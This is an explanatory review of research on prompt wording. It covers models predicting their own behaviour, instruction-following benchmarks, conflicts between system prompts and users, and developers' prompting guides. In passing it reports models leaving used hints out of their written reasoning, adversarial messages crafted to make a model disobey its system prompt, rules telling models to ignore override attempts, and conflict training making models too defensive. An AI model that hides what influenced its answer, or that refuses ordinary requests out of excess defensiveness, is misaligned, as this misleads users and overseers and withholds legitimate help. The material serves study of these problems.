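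Commercial models seem to follow a rule of thumb that the last word of a sentence gets the most stress. GPT-4o gave the last word the highest level of stress 81% of the time, while the readers in these recordings did so 32% of the time. English speakers often do put the main stress near the end of a sentence, so the rule is reasonable for speech in general, even though it fits these recordings poorly.

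The study is about spoken stress, which a model has to infer from plain text. It didn't test whether capitals, which are already visible in the text, make a model more likely to follow an instruction. It is relevant here because a model's answer can leave out information that its internal values contain.

### Predicting what a change of wording will do

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models how wording affects their answers. They ran a prompt several times, changed it, ran it again and recorded whether the usual answer changed. Separately, they showed the model both versions and asked whether the change would affect its answer. Other tasks included estimating how likely the model was to be right and naming the most influential part of a prompt.

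In one example, adding a short misleading statement to a mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When shown both versions of the problem, both models predicted that the answer would stay the same.

Raw accuracy can be misleading in this test, because if changes to the prompt affect only 5% of a model's answers, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of a simple rule like this from each model's score. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.147 on average, where 0 means no better than the rule.

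They describe this as far from the maximum of 1, but no model can reach 1 on most of the tasks. Where the rule already scores 0.95, a perfect model can add only 0.05. The models did better than the comparison with 1 suggests, though they still made basic mistakes.

Training improved the scores but didn't consistently give models an advantage in predicting themselves. A trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model did. Another pair of models, each with the same kind of training, did show an advantage in self-prediction.

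Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found a similar pattern for behaviour more generally. They used nine tests to measure how often models did things such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked the models to predict their own rates in different situations. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

| Question to the model | Correlation |
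|---|---|
| About itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| About itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| About capable AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |

The other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.35, so the self-reports seem to reflect general knowledge of AI assistants. Newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at identifying what was particular to them. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

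### Asking why a model ignored an instruction

In an example close to what users do, Zeng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a problem about how many hours two people need to finish a puzzle and told it to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. In all five runs, the model still gave the correct answer, 1.

They then asked the model which part of the prompt would most change the answer if it were removed. Its response was the instruction it had not followed. Removing that instruction changed none of five answers, while removing the requirement to answer in hours changed all five. The model's explanation was a sensible reading of the prompt, since an order to change the number ought to matter, but it did not match the model's behaviour.

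A model's explanation can also leave out something that influenced its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. Models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning. Similarly, participants in classic psychology experiments confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the causes.

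A model's account of why it ignored an instruction, or of which phrasing it prefers, is a hypothesis to test. Suppose a model writes 300 words when the limit was 100, and its explanation is that the prompt also contained the word "comprehensive". The user can delete that word, run each version of the prompt 20 times and count how many replies stay within the limit. If the counts are about the same, the explanation was probably wrong, or the word made too little difference to matter. To choose between two phrasings, the user can run both and compare the results instead of asking the model which it prefers.

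Since models show little consistent advantage in predicting themselves, a user can just as well ask a different model for ideas. A model's explanations of its mistakes may sometimes speed up the search for better instructions. In one trial by Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a smaller model that rated how wordy answers were. The final error was higher when Opus saw the smaller model's explanations of its mistakes (0.81) than when it saw only the ratings and the correct scores (0.43). After the smaller model had been trained to predict its own output, the error was lower with explanations (0.61) than without them (2.80). Each figure comes from a single run, so the trial shows only that explanations can help or hurt.

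### Following an instruction and reporting on it

Models handle metalanguage (language about language) well when they translate, summarise or answer in one sentence on request, but following such an instruction is a different ability from explaining how it affects the output. To follow "answer in one sentence", a model only needs the instruction to influence the tokens it writes, without having an accurate description of that influence. Similarly, English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though few could state the rule.

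A model can therefore write competently and still predict its own writing badly. In another of Zeng and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its solution to a programming task would use one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of its five attempts did. The model could evidently write the program either way, and its estimate reflected how programmers usually write it.

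In Zhang's role-playing tests, most of the open models could say what their character was able to perceive, but their replies often used speech the character could not understand.

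## Instruction-following benchmarks: where wording stops working

Checking whether a model followed an instruction is often easier than checking whether its account of the instruction is right. A program can count words, search for a keyword or test whether a reply is valid JSON. Researchers call requirements like these constraints and have built many benchmarks from them.

### How a program scores obedience

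The best-known of these benchmarks is IFEval, which Venkateswaran and Contractor used to test their attention boost. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. The score measures whether a response meets the constraints, not how good it is, so 400 words of gibberish would satisfy "at least 400 words".

Another model can judge the replies instead of a program, but it may be far too lenient. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports an example from *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), where each prompt contained up to ten instructions. With all ten, the judge model scored the replies at 66%, while the program scored them at 21%.

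Some benchmarks measure the share of constraints a model satisfies, and others count only the replies that satisfy every constraint. A reply that meets nine out of ten constraints scores 90% under the first method and zero under the second.

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval in 2025. Newer benchmarks are harder because they include more instructions, reworded instructions, prohibitions, or conflicting instructions from different sources.

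### Many instructions at once

Suppose a model follows each instruction with probability p, and following one makes it neither more nor less likely to follow another. The chance that it follows all n is then:

P(all n) = pⁿ

If a model follows each of 20 instructions 98% of the time, and its failures are independent, it follows all 20 in 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of replies. About one reply in three breaks at least one instruction, even though the model rarely breaks any particular one. To follow all 20 in 95% of replies, it would need a success rate of about 99.7% on each.

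Real prompts can be nearly this crowded. The instructions for AI agents collected in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models prompts with 1 to 12 constraints each, drawn from 36 types, and used a program to check the replies against every constraint. The table shows average results over all prompts, then the smallest number of constraints at which fewer than half of the replies satisfied all of them.

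| Model | Constraints satisfied | Replies satisfying all | Falls below half at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 constraints |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6% | 31.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the best models may now manage more. Gemini's score is also doubtful, because Gemini put its answer inside the required tags only 47% of the time. In the other cases, the software scored the whole reply, including any stray reasoning.

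Adding constraints also made each one harder to satisfy. Averaged over the models, the success rate per constraint was close to 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1) for k constraints, which gives 72% for one constraint and 41% for eight. So the 67% in the example above is optimistic. If the other 19 instructions lowered the success rate on each from 98% to 95%, the chance of following all 20 would fall to 36%.

Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of constraints. If replies satisfied each constraint independently 41% of the time, less than 0.1% would satisfy all eight, but 5.7% did. Averaging over strong and weak models can explain most of the gap. For example, if two of the 15 models satisfied all eight constraints in 40% of replies and the others never did, the average would be 5.3%.

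Within a single model, failures on two instructions can also occur together more or less often than chance would predict. If a model follows each instruction 90% of the time and the failures are independent, it follows both 81% of the time. If the failures always occur together, it follows both 90% of the time, and if they never do, 80%.

Failures occur together when two constraints depend on the same feature of the reply. In Vasileva's data, failures on the sentence-count rule and on the rule that initial letters spell out a word had a correlation of 0.50, because a reply with the wrong number of sentences usually breaks both.

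Sometimes a model can't follow one instruction without breaking others. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, describe a prompt with eight instructions, one of which was to answer in JSON. GPT-5-mini answered in JSON and so broke four other instructions, including one that required a heading and one that required lower case throughout. Of the 231 pairs of instructions in their benchmark, 15 were logically impossible to satisfy together. About 12% of the remaining pairs failed together more often than their separate failure rates would predict.

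As Anand and Chattaraj raised the number of instructions from 1 to 20, the share followed fell from about 96% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. These figures exaggerate the effect of adding instructions, because the instructions were drawn at random from a list of 22 that included contradictions. One instruction set a maximum of 50 words and another a minimum of 150. The chance that a set of 20 contains both is (20 × 19) / (22 × 21), or 82%, so a perfect score was usually impossible.

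The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each set of instructions by grouping related ones, merging overlaps and stating which should take priority in a conflict. The share of instructions that GPT-5-mini followed rose by 11.0 percentage points and Gemini's rose by 3.3, but Sonnet's own share did not reliably change. Reordering the instructions or padding them with extra words did little for the two weaker models, so the gains probably came from the clearer content.

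The format and position of rules in a prompt matter less as the number of rules grows. Kutomanov describes an experiment in which Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. With 80 or more, the models produced almost no replies that followed every rule, regardless of the rules' format or position.

### The same instruction in other words

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, wrote ten close variants of every IFEval prompt and gave them to 46 models. A model earned credit for a prompt only if it passed all ten. The score of GPT-5, the most reliable model, dropped by 18.3% from its ordinary level, to about 78%. The smallest Qwen3 model's score dropped by 61.8%.

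Only some of the variants are rewordings. Others add a harmless extra instruction or change the requirement, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", which is harder to meet. Requiring a model to pass all ten prompts would also lower the score even if wording had no effect. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better because its failures clustered in the same sets of ten. The drop therefore doesn't show how much the wording mattered, and ten runs of one unchanged prompt would be a better baseline than a single run.

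The variants changed the model rankings. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th on the original prompts and 7th when it had to pass all ten variants.

### Telling a model what not to write

Users often suspect that telling a model "do not mention X" makes it mention X. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, with 2,500 prompts that have an obvious one-word answer, such as one asking for the capital of France. The model had to answer with a single word other than the obvious one.

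Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give the obvious answer with no prohibition. The chance of breaking the prohibition rose with it, roughly as:

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

If P₀ is 0.1, this gives about 6%, and if P₀ is 0.9, about 39%. The measured rates were 5% for the least likely words and 44% for the most likely.

Naming the forbidden word sometimes backfired by raising its probability. This happened in 27% of the prompts where the model then used the word and in 13% of those where it didn't. In most failures, though, the prohibition lowered the probability too little. Attention didn't explain the difference, since the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. Successes and failures diverged only in the last six of the model's 28 layers.

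This kind of prohibition is unusually hard to follow, because a model that must name the capital of France in one word has no good alternative to "Paris". In longer texts, prohibitions are among the easiest instructions to follow. In Vasileva's tests, models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 90% on average over all prompts. For an exact number of paragraphs, the figures were 100% and 40%. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided given keywords more than 99% of the time, while the older Mixtral 8x7B managed 75%.

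A ban can work even when the forbidden words are tempting. *Don't Say It!* (2026) used the game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using the most obvious related words. Gemma 3 4B avoided those words in 34.0% of its descriptions without a ban, and in 98.5% when given the list in advance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b obeyed the rules 92.3% of the time with reasoning and 72.2% without it.

Models don't always give prohibitions less priority than positive instructions, either. Vasileva included prompts with contradictory rules. When one rule banned a letter and another required a word containing it, the models included the word in 73% of cases and never avoided the letter. When one rule banned digits and another required numbers with a certain sum, they avoided digits in 91% of cases and never produced the required sum.

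### When the system prompt and the user disagree

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the system prompt takes priority over the user's message, using 100 writing tasks and six pairs of contradictory constraints. In one example, the system prompt required at least ten sentences, while the user asked for a blog post about Japan in fewer than five. Swapping which constraint went in the system prompt doubled the 600 combinations to 1,200 test items.

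The six models, all from 2024, followed a single constraint 75% to 91% of the time. When the system prompt and the user's message conflicted, the models followed only the system prompt in an average of 10% (Qwen2.5 7B) to 46% (GPT-4o mini) of replies. The models' default preferences often mattered more than which constraint had priority. When both constraints were in the user's message and neither was given priority, every model preferred lower case to capitals and longer texts to texts of under five sentences. The models rarely pointed out the contradiction. Llama 3.1 70B did so most often, in 20% of replies.

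Better wording helped a good deal. The table shows how often four of the models followed only the system prompt's constraint as the researchers made its priority more explicit.

| Model | System prompt alone | "You must always follow this constraint" | Stated which constraint wins | Same, with both constraints numbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 32.6% | 44.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 63.8% | 36.6% | 71.4% |
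| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.1% | 11.8% | 16.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 10.8% | 20.3% | 37.2% |

Numbering the constraints made the largest difference, presumably because "Constraint 1" identifies exactly which text takes priority. This is hard to use in practice because a developer can't number instructions that users haven't written yet. Moving the priority statement to the user's message worked about as well, which is further evidence that the system label had little effect.

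Social cues seem to influence which constraint a model follows more than the system prompt does. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* reports results for three of the same models with both constraints in the user's message, one attributed to a CEO and the other to an intern, or one attributed to an expert or a majority. The models followed only the higher-status constraint in 31% to 61% of replies, whereas they followed only the system prompt's constraint in 7% to 18%.

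The comparison is less clear than it looks, because a model that ignored status would still follow the CEO's constraint almost half the time. In the system prompt test, the competing constraint came later and next to the task, which may have given it an advantage. The safest conclusion is that the system label did not overcome that advantage, while status clearly swayed at least the largest model, which reached 56% to 61% on the more detailed prompts. Geng and Abend's later experiment with conflicting directives, which had a nonsense baseline, is better evidence that claims of authority work.

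### V-Steer: reducing the user's influence inside the model

The same paper looks inside the models for the cause. In one example, the system prompt asked for English and the user for French. Just before the model wrote "Je", its attention concentrated on the user's instruction, especially in the later layers.

The paper's method, V-Steer, finds the attention heads through which the user's instruction contributes more to the first word than the system prompt does. In those heads, it multiplies the information from the system prompt's constraint by 3.5 and the information from the user's constraint by 0.25, leaving the attention shares unchanged. This raised compliance to between 70% and 92% and reduced deference to the CEO, the expert and the majority to between 8% and 23%.

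The success of V-Steer suggests that the models had processed the system prompt's constraint and could follow it, but gave it too little weight. Using the method to weaken the entire user message also weakens the task it contains, which lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 66.1% to 57.6%. A gentler setting kept accuracy at 64.2% and still raised compliance from 6.8% to 60.6%.

### Training has improved the ranking

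Newer models follow the system prompt much more often when it conflicts with the user's request. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 models and settings on 499 such conflicts, running each conflict five times. Models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average, with 98.3% for GPT-5.4, 93.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.4% for Qwen3 235B. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from *Control Illusion*, because many of *IH-Benchmark*'s rules are prohibitions, which a model can satisfy by refusing the request.

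Some rules remained hard to enforce. Models obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time.

Firmer wording still helped. On a shared set of conflicts, adding clauses that closed loopholes and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. Qwen3 235B rose from 33.1% to 70.6%, while GPT-5.4 could gain at most 1.6 points. The average fell to 85.0% with a third version that also prescribed the exact refusal. Passing that version required both obeying the original rule and giving the prescribed refusal, so the fall doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

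Two training experiments show how developers can strengthen the ranking directly. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a program can check, such as including the word "kiwi", while another model wrote messages designed to make it disobey. The researchers also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything. The model's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score on one test of conflicts between system prompt and user rose from 84% to 95%. Its replies became slightly less attractive to users, and its preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

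Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, used 9,544 examples in which the system prompt and the user's message were each an instruction to transform the other. For example, the system prompt might tell the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. The model should treat the user's instruction as text and put it inside the tags.

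They measured performance under conflict as a percentage of performance without conflict. Training raised this percentage by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5 9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B on tests with quite different conflicts. Average performance on ordinary tasks changed by less than two points. In a few cases the models did better with a conflict than without one, which suggests that training on conflicts alone can make a model too defensive.

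### Three causes of failure

When a model doesn't follow an instruction, its reply doesn't show why. The model may have missed the instruction, understood it but given it too little weight, or been unable to carry it out.

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, examined the written reasoning of Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find out why models mishandle conflicts between a system prompt and a user request. They put up to eight harmless exchanges between the two. When there were no exchanges in between, Qwen3.6 usually noticed both formatting rules but gave priority to the wrong one. As exchanges were added, it increasingly failed to mention the system prompt's rule. In some conflicts about safety rules, Claude reached the right decision in its reasoning but didn't carry it out in its reply. These diagnoses are approximate because written reasoning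 isn't a perfect record of what a model computes.

Changing the wording is most likely to help when the model has missed an instruction. Shortening the prompt or repeating the instruction near the end makes the instruction easier to find. Kutomanov cites work by Mittal in which models disobeyed more often as instructions accumulated, and repeating the instruction at the end restored compliance to 90–100% in many cases.

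Giving an instruction too little weight can look the same from outside. In another of Kariyappa and Suh's tests, the system prompt required English and the user asked for French. As the number of intervening exchanges rose from one to eight, Gemma's compliance fell from 61.7% to zero. Yet when they asked it directly, Gemma almost always identified the conflict and could identify the reply as breaking the rule. The model could still find the instruction but didn't act on it. Stating which instruction takes priority can partly fix this, as the numbered constraints and firmer system prompts did, but the weaker models still failed often.

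Rewording a prompt helps least when the model lacks the ability a task requires. In Vasileva's study, models wrote a sentence that correctly stated its own word count in only 22% of replies, even when that was the only constraint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which almost never used a forbidden keyword, hit a target range on a readability formula only 60% of the time. These tasks require a model to keep an exact count as it writes, and a capitalised "MUST" doesn't help it count. A user can ask for something easier, such as three short paragraphs instead of exactly 137 words, but that changes the request.

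Vasileva also told models to plan before writing, but this did not consistently increase the number of constraints they could handle. Allowing five attempts per prompt raised scores by at most 24 points, less than half the gain expected if the attempts were independent, so the models kept failing on the same prompts.

Having a model check its own reply fixes some kinds of failure better than others. When Vasileva had models check and revise their replies, the share that followed every instruction rose by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and not at all for Claude 4.7 Opus. In Kariyappa and Suh's tests of conflicting formatting rules, self-checks removed 81% to 99% of the failures. A model can correct a broken rule if it recognises the mistake, but a model that miscounts while writing may miscount again while checking. A program that counts the words and sends the reply back is a more reliable way to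 enforce a word limit than any phrasing of the limit.

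## Developers' guidance: what they advise for deployed models

Many of the experiments on prompt wording used models that few products still run, but model developers revise their published prompting guides as new models come out. The guides draw on the developers' own tests and on problems they have seen in use. They seldom include data, so readers usually can't tell how many cases a developer tried or how large the effect was.

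OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut the number of tokens by 41–66% in some internal tests of coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks in many steps). OpenAI calls these ranges directional. A lean prompt can have fewer repeated instructions, fewer examples or simpler tool descriptions, and the figures don't show which of these helped.

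### Anthropic's advice, 2025 and 2026

A tool is a program that a model can call, for example to search the web or edit a file. Earlier Claude models sometimes failed to use a tool when they should have, so developers wrote insistent instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, as of November 2026, warns that such instructions may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use the tool too often, because both respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did. It advises replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...".

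Both versions have the same condition after "when", so this advice is only about how forcefully the instruction is worded. Calm instructions can also be too broad. Anthropic says that telling Opus 4.6 to use a tool "if in doubt" causes overuse, and recommends telling it to use the tool when that would improve its understanding of the problem.

The warning about "CRITICAL" refers to two specific models, but the guide also covers newer ones, up to Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic advises developers to re-check any technique described for a specific model before using it on another. Anthropic still uses emphasis in its own sample prompts. One includes "you MUST read the file before answering", and another has "NEVER" in front of a rule about short bullet points.

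Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for a rule. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. Given this reason, a model could also avoid other things that sound wrong when read aloud, such as tables, which the rule doesn't mention. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* extends the advice to whole requests and suggests stating who the work is for and what they need it for. It reports that the model tends to do better with this context, but gives no figures.

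For formatting, Anthropic advises saying what to do instead of what to avoid. For example, it suggests replacing "Do not use markdown" (the symbols that produce headings, bold type and lists) with a request for flowing paragraphs. Prohibitions were among the easier instructions in benchmarks of longer texts, so this advice doesn't imply that models generally ignore them. The positive version may work better because it contains more information. A reply without markdown could still be a string of fragments. Anthropic also suggests writing the prompt in the style wanted for the output, because removing markdown from a prompt can reduce it in the reply.

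The August 2025 version of Anthropic's guide, which covered Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, contained the advice about reasons, positive phrasing and matching style in nearly the same words. It had nothing about overusing tools or softening forceful language. Anthropic probably added the warning because of how the later models behaved. The advice that stayed the same for 15 months may have remained useful, or nobody may have had a reason to delete it.

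Anthropic's advice on web design also changed. Its 2025 sample prompt was "Don't hold back. Give it your all." The 2026 sample describes the desired fonts, colours, movement and backgrounds, although it still ends with a reminder that it is "critical that you think outside the box!"

### Where OpenAI and Google agree

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to keep "ALWAYS", "NEVER", "must" and "only" for rules that have no exceptions, such as safety rules and required parts of the output. For matters of judgement, it recommends giving the model a rule for deciding, such as searching again if a required fact is missing but not just to improve the phrasing.

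OpenAI's later guides are more concerned with instructions that developers have forgotten about. *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than earlier models but can be more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads. Unclear or conflicting instructions in those files may make it stop work early. *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to reconsider old instructions such as "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra already writes more concisely by default. The guide gives no advice about capitals.

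Google's advice is more about pressure than capitals. In a checklist for prompts that perform badly, Google recommends removing emotional appeals, flattery and artificial pressure. It says lines such as "very bad things will happen if you don't get this correct" sometimes helped the first generation of models, but no longer help and in many cases make results worse. The experiments with threats and tips give more support to the claim that such lines no longer help than to the claim that they make results worse, since most of the effects were small and went in both directions.

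All three companies therefore prefer specific instructions to pressure or blanket rules, and advise developers to test prompts on their own tasks. None of these guides includes a test of capitals alone.

Developers differ on whether to repeat instructions. OpenAI advises stating each instruction once, because repeating "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe, expected actions. Google's prompt template ends with a recap of the main constraints. In its Gemini 3 guide, Google also recommends putting prohibitions and word limits at the end, because the model may drop them if they come too early in a complex prompt. Both companies could be right for their own models. Anthropic used to repeat instructions for Claude and has since found that it can delete the repeats.

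### Why a stronger rule can work worse

Forceful wording may fail on a more responsive model because it removes exceptions that the writer took for granted. The guides support this interpretation with examples rather than controlled tests. Someone who writes "ALWAYS look up the order before answering" usually means "when it's relevant". A new employee would understand that a customer who writes only "thank you" doesn't need a lookup. A model that follows the rule closely will make every needless lookup, including some that a less responsive model would have skipped by accident.

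*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The system prompt used to tell the model to write no comments (notes in the code for human readers) by default, and never more than one short line. Older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted a rule that it knew was wrong for some requests. Some users want more comments, and very complex code may need long ones. The new instruction is to match the surrounding code, including how many comments it has.

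That change was part of a much larger cut, in which Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. This is good evidence that much of the old text was unnecessary for those tests. It is weaker evidence against strong rules, because Anthropic also removed examples and repeated instructions, and ordinary coding tests can miss the rare disaster that a rule was meant to prevent.

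Google gives "What was the profit? Do not infer." as an example of a prompt with too broad an instruction. Given this prompt, Gemini 3 may fail to do basic arithmetic or to combine facts from different parts of a document. The prompt's writer presumably wanted to stop the model from making things up and assumed it could still subtract costs from revenue. Google's replacement tells the model to calculate and deduce from the supplied text and not to use external information. However, another sample prompt in the same guide, meant to keep a model to the facts in a document, includes "Do not assume or infer".

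There are at least two other explanations. Newer models may already use tools about as often as they should, so extra urging makes them overuse tools. Emphasis may also give one instruction too much weight relative to the rest of the prompt, much as strong boosts to attention made models refuse harmless requests. Both explanations fit Anthropic's "CRITICAL" example better than the explanation of lost exceptions does, because the emphatic version already states when to use the tool.

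### Rewriting a rule and testing it

Suppose a shop's assistant can look up orders, and its system prompt contains this rule:

> CRITICAL: You MUST ALWAYS look up the order before answering.

A version with a condition and a reason might be:

> Look up the order when the answer depends on its current status, because delivery dates can change after we send the confirmation email. Answer general questions, such as how to return an item, without a lookup.

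The reason helps with cases that the condition doesn't clearly cover. A customer who asks whether a present will arrive by Friday hasn't mentioned the order's status, but the model can work out that the date may have changed.

To compare the two versions, the developer could collect 100 past messages, 50 that need a lookup and 50 that don't. A person should decide which are which before seeing any results. The developer then runs every message ten times with each version, to allow for variation between runs, and keeps the model, settings and rest of the prompt the same. Here are some invented results:

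| Version | Missed lookups | Needless lookups |
|---|---|---|
| Emphatic rule | 10 of 500 (2%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Condition with a reason | 25 of 500 (5%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |

The emphatic rule prevents 15 missed lookups but causes 170 needless ones. A developer who counted only missed lookups would keep it, but it is the better choice only if a missed lookup does more than about 11 times as much harm as a needless one (170 / 15). That might be true if a lookup costs almost nothing and a wrong delivery date loses a customer.

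Whether the emphatic rule is justified also depends on how often messages need a lookup. If only one message in ten does, then per 100 messages the rule prevents 0.3 missed lookups (10 × 3%) and adds 30.6 needless ones (90 × 34%). A missed lookup would have to be at least 102 times as harmful as a needless one to justify the rule.

Each message runs ten times, so two unusual messages could account for all 15 extra missed lookups. The developer should therefore compare the results message by message and try the version that did better on new messages before relying on it.

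The rewrite also changes the emphasis, the condition and the reason together, so testing two more versions would help to separate their effects. One is a calm form of the old rule, "Look up the order before every answer." The other is the new text with "CRITICAL" and "MUST" added. If the old rule causes many needless lookups because it allows no exceptions, the calm version will cause them too. If the emphatic wording is the problem, they will appear with the emphatic version of the new text. OpenAI similarly recommends shortening a prompt by removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests.

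The test messages are worth keeping because the model can change while the prompt stays the same. For example, Google now automatically sends requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to a notice in *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

Some rules have no exceptions and should not be softened. Anthropic's recommended text for agents that handle money forbids Claude to send a payment, even when a person says they have approved it. The text uses the word "Never", but not in all capitals. Anthropic cautions that this wording guides Claude but doesn't enforce the rule. If an agent must never pay, the company advises giving it a tool that can only request a payment, and no tool that can move money.

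### What a role is supposed to do

Anthropic's 2026 guide recommends giving Claude a role in the system prompt because a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone", and adds that even one sentence makes a difference. It doesn't say that a role makes answers more accurate. This fits the controlled experiments, in which expert roles often changed the style and depth of answers but rarely made them more accurate.

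Anthropic's example of a role is "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python", followed by a question about sorting a list. The role specifies the programming language, which the question doesn't name. "Answer in Python" might work just as well.

OpenAI's suggested structure for GPT-5.5 prompts also begins with a role, in one or two sentences about the model's function, context and job. A separate part covers personality, and OpenAI warns against using it to make up for unclear goals. Google lists a persona as optional in its table of prompt components and describes it as one way to influence style and tone.

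Google's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for general users, defines a persona as "the expertise you want AI to draw from". Its example is a seasoned advertising writer writing a tagline for a washing machine. A role may well help there, because the task is mostly about style. But the definition also suggests that a role helps a model draw on what it knows, and the experiments offer little support for that.

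Roles can also interfere with other instructions. Google warns that Gemini 3 sometimes ignores other instructions in order to maintain an assigned persona. Ji and colleagues measured a large drop in instruction-following when Gemini 3 Flash was given a role. A developer whose software depends on an exact format should therefore test the prompt without the role.
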